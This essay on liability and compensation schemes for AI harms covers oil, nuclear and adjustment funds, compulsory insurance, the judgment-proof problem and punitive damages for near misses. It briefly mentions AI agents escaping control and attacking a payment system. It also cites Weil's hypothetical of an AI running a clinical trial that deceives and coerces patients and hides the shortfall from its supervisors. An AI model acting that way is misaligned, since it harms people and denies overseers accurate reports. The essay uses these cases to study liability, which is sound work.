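The European Union created the Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2007 to show solidarity with workers who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)140*. The fund pays for retraining and help with finding work, but not for lost wages. EU lawmakers extended it in 2009 to workers who lost their jobs because of the financial crisis, and later to large redundancies from any cause, including automation. A government applying for money therefore doesn't have to separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by trade or high interest rates.

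In May 2026 the EU extended the fund again, to workers who are about to lose their jobs, according to the law firm Gruia Dufaut's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026). Workers at a restructuring company's suppliers can also get help if the company shows that its own job cuts caused theirs, according to a European Parliament summary. A call centre in Manila that loses its contract with a Chicago bank is this kind of supplier, but the fund only covers workers in the EU.

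Its budget is also small. The European Parliament (2026) described a grant of 210,000 euros as about 0.6 percent of the maximum available that year, which implies a maximum of about 35 million euros. If a tenth of the 1.9 million workers in the Philippine outsourcing industry lost their jobs, that would provide about 184 euros for each of them.

### Matching the schemes to AI losses

The oil scheme is the best model for incidents. Suppose the attack by escaped AI agents costs a country's payment system 200 million dollars, and the developer has to carry 50 million in insurance. An international fund would then owe the other 150 million, which it could raise with a one-off charge of 0.15 percent on the assumed 100 billion dollars of AI revenue. The victim would not have to show that the host government had failed to supervise anyone.

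A systemic shock could cost a hundred times as much, and the charge would then have to rise to about 20 percent of revenue. The nuclear scheme handles rare, large losses better because reactor owners commit to paying in advance but pay only if an accident happens. However, it spreads the cost over 95 reactors. A dozen AI developers paying 158 million dollars each would raise only 1.9 billion, so each would have to promise much more than a reactor owner does, or governments would have to add a layer of public funding.

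Only the European adjustment fund has a trigger suited to AI disruption. Its money comes from a budget that EU member states already share. The United States and the Philippines share no such budget, and a voluntary version would have the same weakness as the climate Fund.

None of the schemes could cover a catastrophic loss. Iraq's 52.4 billion dollars, by far the largest payout in the table, took three decades to collect, even though the country has some of the world's biggest oil reserves.

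### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes nuclear-style rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, limited and exclusive:

- It is strict because the developer can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act more independently of their users.
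- It is limited because insurers would otherwise charge prohibitive premiums. Trout thinks that a cap far above, say, 200 billion dollars would make developers do less rather than take more care.
- It is exclusive because a single liable party means fewer lawsuits and lets insurers know how much they could lose.

Developers would also have to buy insurance because they are partly judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the full damages, so the part they cannot pay does not deter them. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. If it had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $1 billion a year, and the developer would have a reason to spend more on safety.

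Trout adds that the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium set by an outsider would correct that error.

Insurers would also act as a kind of regulator. Because they would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, they would not be competing and could share the cost of inspections and safety research. In the nuclear industry, members of the mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. After the institute showed one utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings that managers had ignored, the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

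The argument for compulsory insurance is convincing, but it depends on insurers being able to judge the risk. Insurers have no accident statistics for catastrophes that have not happened, so Trout expects them to model how an accident could unfold, as they do for reactors. But engineers understand a reactor's cooling system much better than anyone understands why an AI model acts as it does. The sums are also larger, since 200 billion dollars is about 12 times the American nuclear pool. Trout relies on government schemes for risks that insurers cannot cover.

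### Industry money or public money

An earlier proposal would leave ordinary cases to the courts and create a fund for the rest. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020, first published in 2019), Erdélyi and Erdélyi point out that courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. But AI can fail in ways that nobody expects. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it learned to look for snow.

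Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits. Victims could claim when a lawsuit would be hopeless or too expensive, and would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. AI companies would have to take part, because otherwise mainly the riskiest would join. They would fund the schemes without public money, paying in advance and according to their risk.

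Erdélyi and Erdélyi's design depends on the assumption that a shock large enough to empty the funds is "a highly remote possibility", though they concede this could change. That assumption looks less safe after the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They also want separate funds for sectors such as health and finance, but if many companies build on the same foundation model, one fault could drain several funds at once.

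Tran accepts no-fault payments for AI but doubts that the public should finance them. Governments backed vaccine schemes because mass vaccination protects everyone. Private companies develop AI mostly for profit, and if the state covered their losses, they would keep the gains while taxpayers carried the risk. The companies might then take less care, and governments might compete to attract them with weak rules. Tran allows an exception where a government takes part in the risky activity or directly benefits from it.

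That exception may be large. A government that takes a share of chip revenue, as the United States arranged to do with Nvidia and AMD, has a weak case for calling AI losses a private matter.

### What would count as an accident?

Eligibility is easier to decide for an oil fund, because a claimant has to show only that oil from a tanker did the damage. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and Trout's main answer is a set of possible criteria, such as the amount of the loss, the type of technical failure or damage to critical infrastructure. These would cover an attack on a power grid but are less clear for near misses. The intrusion at Hugging Face did limited damage, and experts could argue for years about whether it "easily could have" led to a catastrophe.

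A simpler approach, used in vaccine schemes, is to publish a list of harms and presume that the product caused them. An AI fund's list could include unauthorised access to a government network by an AI agent, or a payment outage that lasts more than a day and in which investigators find AI involvement. The list would need frequent updates, and people whose harm was not yet on it would lose out.

Neither Trout's scheme nor the guarantee funds would compensate an exporting country whose clients switch to AI, however an accident is defined. Trout's scheme requires a dangerous event, and the guarantee funds cover only unexpected failures.

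### Models without an operator

Channelling liability to the operator works for nuclear power because every reactor has a licensed, identifiable operator, but anyone can download an open-weight AI model, change it and run it privately. Under Trout's rules, the original developer would presumably be liable for a catastrophe even if someone else had removed the model's safeguards. The developer's insurer could not inspect that person's computers and might refuse to cover open models. If liability instead fell on whoever runs the model, Tran points out that start-ups and small firms, particularly in poorer countries, could not bear it.

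The oil funds have already paid for a spill whose polluter nobody could find. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and nearly two years later investigators still did not know who had owned it. By the end of 2025 the oil fund had paid nearly 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, about 6.5 million US dollars. It could pay because its money comes from oil receivers worldwide rather than from the ship.

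A levy on AI services or chips could likewise compensate the victims of an untraceable model. Careful companies would then pay for damage caused by careless ones. Oil receivers tolerate this at 4 pence a tonne, but they might not if uninsured ships became common. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that delegates at a November 2025 meeting worried that the growing "dark fleet" of poorly insured tankers, many carrying Russian oil, could leave the fund with larger bills. The problem would be worse for AI from the start because downloaded models are already widely used.

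### Schemes without the great powers

Tran doubts that the United States and China would agree on liability rules while they compete over AI, and notes that China has stayed outside both main nuclear liability regimes. Trout's proposal needs no treaty, since a single country can require its own developers to carry insurance. But only the country where the developers are based could do this, and its government might fear giving its rivals an advantage.

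The oil funds operate without full participation from the United States, which is only an observer, or China, which takes part only for Hong Kong. They can do so because the scheme depends on where oil arrives and where the damage occurs. India accounts for 17 percent of the oil on which members' companies pay contributions, and Japan and South Korea for about 10 percent each. A victim in a member state can claim compensation regardless of the ship's flag. Ships from non-member states also need an insurance certificate for their cargo before they may enter a member's port.

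Countries that buy AI services could copy both rules. They could charge a levy on AI sales at home and require any developer that sells there to carry insurance, wherever it is based. This would improve on a customer coalition that taxes its own AI purchases and sends the money abroad, because it would protect the buying countries' own citizens. But it would leave out countries that didn't join, and it would still invite American retaliation. The rules would also be hard to enforce on downloaded models, which don't pass through anything like a port.

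### Why states accepted binding schemes

Companies asked for some of these schemes. Reactor builders and vaccine makers would not go ahead without protection from ruinous claims, so a cap on liability was worth paying for. AI developers have raised huge sums without a cap, so for now they have little reason to pay a fixed premium to avoid the uncertainty of the courts. That could change if ordinary insurers began to exclude AI, as American property insurers exclude nuclear accidents, or if a court ordered a developer to pay billions.

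The small number of parties also helped. The AI developers and chipmakers who might pay a levy are few too, but millions of businesses decide how to use the models.

Disasters can speed up agreement on compensation. The *Torrey Canyon* spill led to the oil conventions within a few years, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to the Compensation Commission within months. But Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act 22 years before Three Mile Island, and states adopted the space convention six years before Cosmos 954 fell on Canada. AI has so far caused embarrassing incidents but no disaster with large, undisputed costs. The space convention suggests that states don't need to wait for such a disaster before agreeing on a scheme.

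That convention is also the best evidence that rivals can agree to a liability treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War. Each launched satellites and could be hit by the other's, and both probably expected the damage to be small. The United States and China are in a similar position over escaped AI agents, since each hosts developers and has networks to protect. Lost export jobs are different, because the Philippines has no leading AI developer whose products might eliminate American or Chinese export jobs.

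## Why can catastrophe-level losses not be compensated afterwards?

Iraq needed three decades to pay 52.4 billion dollars for invading Kuwait. It managed this because it still had oil to sell, Kuwait's people were there to receive the money, and an outside body handled the claims. After an AI catastrophe, any of these conditions might be missing. Payment could fail for four reasons:

1. Money cannot restore the victims.
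2. The party that caused the loss cannot afford to pay.
3. Everyone suffers at once, so nobody is left to share the cost.
4. The courts, banks and governments that would order and deliver the payment have stopped working.

These four reasons are independent. Money can't bring back someone killed in a road accident, even if the driver is rich and the courts work perfectly. A bankrupt polluter can't pay for damage, even if money would easily repair it. Some of the reasons apply to ordinary harms, while others apply only to enormous ones.

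### No payment restores the dead

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defines full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without the harm. Let $u(w)$ be a person's wellbeing with wealth $w$ if nothing happens, and $v(w)$ their wellbeing with the same wealth after an injury. Full compensation is the sum $m$ for which

$$v(w+m) = u(w)$$

For a broken arm, such a sum may well exist. For death it doesn't, because $v$ stays the same however large $m$ becomes.

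The argument assumes that compensation has to benefit the person who was harmed, and that a dead person can no longer benefit. The second assumption is open to challenge, since most people want their children to do well after they die, and a payment to the family serves that wish. But such a payment mainly makes up for what the family has lost, and it doesn't give the dead person back the years they would have lived.

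None of this requires life to be infinitely valuable. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, rejects that idea because it would mean never giving up any amount of the more valuable thing, however small, for any amount of the less valuable one. People who drive to work accept a small risk of death for a modest gain, so they evidently don't treat their lives this way. Goodin asks instead how one thing can stand in for another, and distinguishes two kinds of compensation:

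- Means-replacing compensation gives people a new way to pursue the same goals. A blind person gets a sighted assistant, or someone who has lost a leg gets an artificial one.
- Ends-displacing compensation gives people something else to enjoy. A bereaved person gets a Mediterranean cruise.

Many economists would see no important difference. They would say the cruise fully compensates the bereaved person if it makes that person as happy as before. Goodin replies that the person is as well off but "differently off", because someone else has changed what their life is about. He compares this to having your house sold without your consent, even at an excellent price that you would have accepted if asked. So he thinks ends-displacing compensation cannot justify a policy that takes something irreplaceable from people against their will.

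Existing compensation schemes mostly cover losses that money can replace. Goodin cites a late-1970s Oxford survey of 18 kinds of financial support for ill or injured people in Britain. Only four or five included anything for pain or lost abilities, and the amounts were usually small. The others covered lost income and extra expenses.

Neither kind of compensation can help someone who has died, because they have no goals left to pursue, old or new. This is as true of the roughly 1,500 people killed by the flood in Nepal as of the victims of a global catastrophe, so it can't by itself explain why catastrophes are special. But it matters more where deaths make up most of the loss, as in Newman and Noy's estimate for extreme weather.

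### A drowned homeland

People can also survive irreplaceable losses, including some caused by climate change. *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2017) applies Goodin's distinction to the harms the Fund is supposed to address.

An object can be replaceable for one purpose but not for another. In a 2005 petition, Inuit groups complained that climate change was reducing the caribou herds they hunted. The local shop may sell other food to replace the caribou meat. But the petition also described hunting as a central part of Inuit life, with its own skills and knowledge, and other food can't replace that. Page and Heyward suggest listening to how people explain an object's importance. Someone who sees a stretch of coast as useful land will talk about what it produces, while someone whose ancestors are buried there will talk about its history.

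A fund could not rely on this test alone, because claimants would soon learn which answers bring in more money. Page and Heyward admit that the distinction can be hard to draw. That difficulty helps explain why the small islands' 1991 proposal covered non-economic loss but left the method of valuing it to be decided later.

The hardest loss to compensate is that of an entire country. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, reviews several schemes for people whose islands become uninhabitable. One would give them the right to settle elsewhere, and another would give them a passport that lets them choose any country. More ambitious schemes would have polluting states give up territory, or redraw borders, so that the islanders could govern themselves again. These proposals would restore important rights, but Madock argues that none would restore the homeland. Its value lies partly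 in its history and its people's attachment to that place, so even an exact copy would not replace it.

Madock acknowledges that the argument has limits. Some people feel no attachment to where they come from, and a homeland nobody cared about would have no such value. A young islander who already plans to emigrate might consider a good passport enough compensation. For others, the loss may be permanent however much they receive.

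The limits of compensation therefore apply beyond AI. If automated systems gradually displaced a language or a craft, the people who lived by it could be left, like the Inuit hunters, with enough income to live on but without the activity that mattered to them.

### A company that owes more than it owns

The second reason is the judgment-proof problem, which Trout's compulsory insurance for developers is meant to solve. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with 30,000 dollars, who has no more reason to avoid a 100,000-dollar accident than a 30,000-dollar one.

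Suppose an AI company is worth 100 billion dollars, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10 trillion. For 2 billion dollars, the company could halve that chance to 0.5 percent. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities before and after the safety measure, $L$ the loss and $A$ the company's assets. The expected benefits are

$$\text{to society: } (p_0-p_1)L = 0.005 \times 10{,}000 = 50 \text{ billion dollars}$$

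$$\text{to the company: } (p_0-p_1)\min(A,L) = 0.005 \times 100 = 0.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Society gains 25 times what the measure costs, but the company would spend 2 billion to reduce its expected liability by half a billion. If it cares only about money, it won't take the measure.

The company would need assets of 400 billion dollars to break even on this measure. A company worth a trillion dollars would pay for it, since its expected liability would fall by 5 billion, but would reject an equally effective measure that cost 6 billion. Having more assets therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it.

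The calculation above assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that this can give a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes its liability entirely instead of making it less likely. If a court would count the 2-billion-dollar measure as reasonable care, the company compares that cost with an expected liability of 1 billion dollars, which is 1 percent of its 100 billion in assets. It still does nothing, but it would now need only 200 billion dollars in assets to break even.

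Voluntary insurance is unlikely to close the gap. If the person with 30,000 dollars bought full cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. For the AI company, the share would be 99 percent. A fair premium for the whole risk would be 1 percent of 10 trillion dollars, or 100 billion dollars, which is the entire value of the company. Nobody would buy such a policy unless the law required it, and a company that had to buy it could hardly continue training its model.

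Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers two ways to require that parties be able to pay for harm they cause. One is to allow only parties with enough assets to engage in an activity, which may exclude some whose activity is worthwhile. The other is compulsory insurance, which tends to make parties take more care if insurers can observe that care and less if they can't, which may be the case with AI.

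In the model, the company responds only to what it might have to pay. Real managers may also fear prison, and Shavell thinks criminal penalties can deter people with too few assets to be deterred by damages. Even without legal penalties, managers have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that might kill them and their families. But that reason doesn't extend to everyone else's lives, and it is weak in people who have convinced themselves that the danger is remote.

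Governments can pay much more than companies. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) notes that governments have long acted as insurers of last resort, for instance against terrorism and nuclear accidents, partly because they could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. But Trout, who wants developers to pay for the risk in advance, calls AI an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because even governments could not pay after an existential disaster.

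### Everyone suffers at once

Insurance depends on most members of a pool being unharmed in any given year, so that their contributions can pay for the few who suffer a loss. This fails if the same event hits every member.

Suppose 100 countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing 10 billion dollars to an AI failure. Each pays its expected annual loss of 100 million dollars into a shared fund, which collects 10 billion a year. If the failures are independent, one country a year is hit on average, and more than five are hit in the same year only about once in 1,900 years. A reserve of 50 billion dollars is therefore almost always enough. But if every country depends on the same model and its failure hits them all at once, claims of 1 trillion dollars arrive together about once a century, and paying them would take 100 years of contributions.

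More members would help in the first case but not in the second. Let $n$ be the number of members, $p$ the probability of a loss of size $L$, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two members' losses, from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always coincide. The variance of the average loss per member is

$$p(1-p)L^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right)$$

As the pool grows, $1/n$ shrinks towards zero, but the part that contains $\rho$ does not. In the example, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is about 100 million dollars per country if losses are independent and about 1 billion if they coincide. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 100 million to about 330 million, and doubling the membership to 200 countries then lowers it only to about 320 million.

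AI losses could be highly correlated because many products share the same few foundation models, whereas earthquakes in Japan and Chile have no such common cause.

Correlated losses can still be compensated in some cases. A pool can save for longer or borrow from outsiders whom the event spared, although the world as a whole has no outside lender. Nearly every country suffered in the COVID-19 pandemic, but many governments still borrowed money to support their citizens. They could do so because most production continued and lenders still had something to lend.

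Transfers remain useful even if every country is hit, because some are usually hit harder. Suppose half the world economy loses 15 percent of its income and the other half loses 2 percent. Transfers could even this out to 8.5 percent each. The worst-hit countries would be much better off than without transfers, but every country would still be poorer than before the catastrophe. Full compensation for all is impossible when everyone is a victim, because payments only move losses from one party to another.

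### Nobody is left to enforce the payment

The fourth reason is that a right to compensation is worth little without working institutions to enforce it, and people take those institutions for granted. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) illustrates the need for enforcement with a cabbage patch. If Taney owns the patch and the bigger Marshall wants a cabbage, Marshall will get it unless the state intervenes. The state is involved even when a court rejects a claim for compensation, because it then stops the victim's friends from taking the money by force.

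Paying compensation also requires working institutions. A state that owes money to a million people has to know who they are, and their banks have to be open. The money is useful only if people can buy food, medicine or building materials with it. After a cyberattack that disabled the payment system, a fund might have enough money but be unable to pay anyone.

Societies can sometimes enforce payment without courts. Calabresi and Melamed quote a 1972 newspaper report about Peter Howard, an Englishman in New Guinea who had killed a member of the Jiga tribe in a car accident. The tribe threatened to kill him unless he paid, and the police admitted they couldn't protect him, so he handed over four bulls and 1,200 dollars. The tribe could enforce its custom only because Howard was within its reach, and it could not have done the same to a company on another continent.

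Outside institutions can also step in. Iraq occupied Kuwait for about seven months, and the UN later ran a claims process for the victims. The argument therefore applies fully only if the institutions of the victim, the payer and possible helpers all fail. That would take a very large disaster, or one that struck institutions directly.

Climate change offers a smaller example here too. If rising seas submerge an island state, its people may become stateless, as Madock points out. The government that would have brought their claim might no longer exist, even though courts and banks elsewhere would still work.

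### From a flood to a year of world output

The table shows how each reason for failure applies to losses of different sizes. It uses the same 100-billion-dollar company and a world output of roughly 120 trillion dollars a year. The entries on sharing and institutions are rough judgements, because both depend on how the damage is distributed.

| Loss | Share of world output | Can money restore the victims? | How much can the company pay? | Can others share the cost? | Do institutions survive? |
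|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in Nepal, 4.7 billion dollars | 0.004% | Not the dead | All of it | Yes | Yes |
| 100 billion dollars | 0.08% | Not the dead | All of it, and is then ruined | Yes | Almost certainly |
| 1 trillion dollars | 0.8% | Not the dead | 10% | Yes, if most countries escape | Probably |
| 10 trillion dollars | 8% | Not the dead | 1% | Only in part | Perhaps not in the worst-hit countries |
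| 120 trillion dollars | 100% | Few of them | 0.1% | Hardly | Unlikely |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | No | Nothing | No | No |

Money cannot compensate people who have died, whatever the size of the loss. The company can pay at most 100 billion dollars, far less than any loss that would threaten the world economy, and a start-up with 50 million dollars could pay at most 50 million. This makes the judgment-proof problem the most relevant of the four in practice, because the damage from a single bad accident could exceed a developer's assets while leaving courts, banks and governments intact.

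A loss is hard to share when it hits most of the possible contributors, and that depends on how widely it is spread as well as how large it is. A 10-trillion-dollar loss confined to one rich country might be easier to share than a 1-trillion-dollar loss spread over every poor country. Whether institutions fail also depends on more than the size of the loss. A stock market crash can wipe out trillions of dollars while the courts stay open, and a small country can lose its government in a disaster that barely affects world output.

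A loss becomes unpayable when it destroys the capacity to produce. In principle, the world could pay off even 120 trillion dollars in 50 years by setting aside 2 percent of its output each year, but only if people, farms and factories survive to produce that output.

Most harmful AI outcomes would be far less severe than extinction, and many would be smaller than the flood in Nepal. Existing compensation schemes are good models for those. But a rare large loss can have a higher expected cost than frequent small ones combined. A 10 percent chance of a 10-billion-dollar accident has an expected cost of 1 billion dollars, while the 1 percent chance of a 10-trillion-dollar loss has an expected cost of 100 billion. A scheme that covered only the smaller accident would leave out 99 percent of the expected damage.

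### What payment can still do for survivors

Partial payment still helps when full compensation is impossible. Survivors need houses, medical care and schools, which money can pay for, and a child who has lost both parents needs support even though no sum makes up for their deaths. Nepal could make good use of 20 million dollars, although it would cover only a tiny part of the reconstruction.

Where money can't restore what people have lost, Page and Heyward suggest adding public apologies, memorials, or a commitment not to let the same thing happen again, which lawyers call satisfaction. In *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, Hayenhjelm describes a widely held view that money does not fully repair a moral wrong without an apology or punishment. She also distinguishes payments that express regret from those that only make up for a loss. The climate Fund's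 payments only make up for losses, because rich states insisted that contributing would not be an admission of liability. If the widely held view is right, part of the wrong would remain even if the Fund could pay every claim.

Payment can also serve a purpose even when it does little for the victim. Goodin mentions courts that award damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain injuries prevent them from knowing what they have lost. These awards ensure that injuring someone severely doesn't cost less than injuring them slightly. This works only if the defendant can pay, so it fails in the same cases as other kinds of liability.

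### The price of a small risk and the price of a death

People regularly accept money for a risk of dying. Workers on oil rigs and high buildings often earn extra for the danger, and governments use such choices to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 500 dollars for a job with a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they receive 5 million dollars, and on average one of them dies. Economists call this 5 million dollars the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people accept for a small risk, so it doesn't show that 5 million dollars would compensate for a death.

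But each worker accepted 500 dollars for a 0.01 percent risk of death, and none agreed to die for 5 million dollars. As the risk rises, the worker becomes less likely to live to spend the money, and each additional dollar tends to be worth less to someone who already has many.

A simple model shows how quickly the price can rise. Suppose a person with $x$ million dollars has wellbeing $x/(x+0.25)$, which can approach 1 but never reach it, and wellbeing after death is zero. Someone with 1 million dollars then starts at 0.8. To accept a risk $p$ of death, the person needs a sum $m$, in millions of dollars, for which

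$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1+m}{1+m+0.25} = 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{p}{0.2-p}$$

| Risk of death | Price if every unit of risk cost the same | Price the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 dollars | 500 dollars |
| 1% | 50,000 dollars | about 53,000 dollars |
| 10% | 500,000 dollars | 1 million dollars |
| 19% | 950,000 dollars | 19 million dollars |
| 20% or more | 1 million dollars or more | no sum is enough |

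The 20 percent limit comes from the assumptions, and a person who valued extra money more would accept higher risks. But if wellbeing after death is zero, the left side of the equation is zero at a risk of 100 percent, so no amount of money makes certain death acceptable in this model. Someone who cared enough about their heirs might still agree to die for a payment to them, but that would be their own choice.

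Goodin uses an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser to show that preventing a loss and insuring against it are worth different amounts. A woman would pay 5,000 dollars for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 percent. This suggests she values a healthy breast at 5,000/0.05 = 100,000 dollars. But she might rationally insure only for the medical costs, because a larger payout would not give her the breast back.

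A global risk is also more than the sum of personal risks. Suppose 8 billion people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If the deaths are independent, about 800,000 people die, and the survivors can raise their orphans and continue their work. If the risk is a single event that kills everyone or no one, each person's chance of dying is the same, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. A price based only on people's own chances of dying would be the same in both cases and would leave out the loss of their families, their societies and all later generations.

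Most people have not consented to the risk from AI, unlike workers who chose a dangerous job. Payment after a death can't help the person who died, so Nozick considers paying everyone exposed to the risk while they are alive, but he expects the costs of calculating and making these payments to be enormous. He also doubts that ordinary risk-sharing is fair to children, who may die before they gain anything from the activities that endangered them.

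### When to forbid a harm instead of pricing it

If no one can pay for a harm afterwards, the law may have to prevent it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways to protect what belongs to someone:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to obtain the owner's consent, usually by paying a price both accept.
- Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body.
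- Under an inalienability rule, the owner can't give it up at all in some or all circumstances, even willingly.

The same house can fall under all three. Its owner can normally refuse to sell, the government can take it for a road and pay compensation, and a court can cancel a sale the owner made while drunk.

Liability rules are useful when asking for consent is impractical. Drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian they might hit, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for accidents. A liability rule might suit AI for the same reason, since no developer could ask 8 billion people for permission, and a single refusal could stop everyone. But such a rule requires a credible price for the harm and a party able to pay it, and both may be missing in a catastrophe.

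Calabresi and Melamed discuss a similar case, in which a landowner wants to sell to a polluter whose pollution would harm many neighbours. If the compensation would be so high that no buyer would pay it, calculating it is a waste of effort, and forbidding the sale is more efficient. They also note that later generations might inherit environmental damage they can't reverse, which could be a reason to prevent today's owners from selling their right to clean air. Later generations can't negotiate either, and an AI catastrophe could leave them with a damaged world or prevent them from existing.

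The comparison holds only if the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, as Calabresi and Melamed assume it does for the pollution. This is much less obvious for AI, which may also cure diseases and make poor countries richer. A ban on all AI research would prevent some catastrophes but impose large losses on people who would have benefited from the research.

Nozick gives several reasons to forbid an act even when the person who commits it offers to compensate the victims. Some injuries can't be compensated. A person who takes a risk may turn out to be too poor to pay. And some acts frighten people even if they know they will be paid. Most people would spend the month worrying if they were told that a stranger might break their arm and then pay them 2,000 dollars. Nobody would compensate the people whose arms were never broken for their fear.

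Nozick's argument doesn't imply that every risky activity should be illegal. Running trains may put passers-by at the same risk as forcing them to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough empty chambers, but society allows trains because they are valuable. Nozick considers a cutoff based on expected harm, so that a severe harm would justify a ban at a lower probability, but he finds no principled way to say where a theory of natural rights should set it. He also recognizes that a ban can burden people who might never have hurt anyone, such as someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. He takes seriously the claim that those who gain safety from such a ban should compensate the people it restricts for the disadvantage.

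These arguments support bans on particular actions better than a ban on all AI. Calabresi and Melamed likewise consider a general ban on pollution unrealistic but accept limits on how much people may pollute. A state could let courts deal with faulty tax software, since a company can repay the loss. It could also forbid developers to give an untested agent control over a national power grid, where the worst failure could kill people and cause losses far greater than the developer's assets.

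## What could be done before the loss?

A ban suits the few actions that could cause harm too great for anyone to compensate. It works less well for dangers that regulators have not yet identified, because developers can still take any risk the law does not prohibit. Some scholars would therefore make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through lawsuits over smaller accidents, a government fee on training AI models, or compulsory insurance.

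### Damages for a near miss

American courts can sometimes award punitive damages, a sum added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using these damages to charge AI companies for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them instead of telling its human supervisors about the shortfall. Some patients fall ill and sue. Compensation covers their illness, but the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive people to complete a task. The company could not have known beforehand that the damage would stay so small.

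Suppose that releasing this system created a 1-in-10,000 chance of a 10-trillion-dollar loss, far more than the company or its insurers could pay. The expected uninsurable loss $N$ is then 1 billion dollars. If there was also a 10 percent chance $p$ of a smaller accident that a court could deal with, the punitive damages after such an accident are

$$\frac{N}{p} = \frac{1 \text{ billion}}{0.1} = 10 \text{ billion dollars}$$

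Before the release, the company faces a 10 percent chance of paying 10 billion dollars, so its expected payment is 1 billion, the same as the expected loss it imposes on others. If it halves the risk of catastrophe, its expected payment falls by 500 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount to do so.

This is a special case of Weil's formula, which divides the bill among several victims. A victim's share $S$ of the punitive damages is

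$$S = N\cdot\frac{C_P}{C_T}\cdot\frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

Here $C_P$ is the victim's own compensation and $C_T$ is the total compensation the company could have expected to pay. $E_P$ measures how closely the victim's injury relates to the catastrophe, and $E_A$ is the average of this measure over all injuries. $E_P$ is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. With a single possible accident, $C_T = pC_P$ and the last fraction is 1, which gives $N/p$.

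Under the formula, companies gain nothing by making only the smaller accidents less likely. If a company cut the probability of these accidents from 10 to 5 percent but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the damages would double to 20 billion and the expected payment would still be 1 billion. The exception is a company that prevents the smaller accidents altogether, because then no case reaches a court.

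Courts would also need to know how large a loss must be before it is uninsurable. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said the largest existing policies cover around $10 billion, although the paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. Courts could start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that shows it can buy more cover.

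### Four objections from Trout

Trout doubts that this use of punitive damages would survive in court. Under existing law, defendants owe punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution's Due Process Clause limits their size relative to compensation. The Supreme Court has indicated that it will accept few awards of ten or more times the compensation. If the deceived patients received 50 million dollars in total, punitive damages of 10 billion would be 200 times as much. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil admits that the necessary changes are "big asks" for a court and thinks a legislature is more likely to make them. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit on size would still apply.

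Near misses may also be hard to find. An AI system might cause no accidents that reveal the danger before a catastrophe, and Weil concedes in a post published by LawAI, a research institute, that the proposal would not work for such risks. Worse, companies might learn to prevent these revealing accidents without making their systems much safer. Weil hopes to limit this by basing damages mainly on injuries closely related to the catastrophe, and by requiring insurance before a company trains or releases a system.

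Trout expects juries' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil replies that juries already award damages for pain and suffering, and that their estimates need only be right on average. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that any policy on risk needs an estimate of that risk. But if a company can't pay the highest awards, it expects to pay less than the average award, even when that average is right. Suppose juries award nothing in half of all cases and 20 billion dollars in the other half. The average award is 10 billion, but a company that can pay only 15 billion expects to pay 7.5 billion per case.

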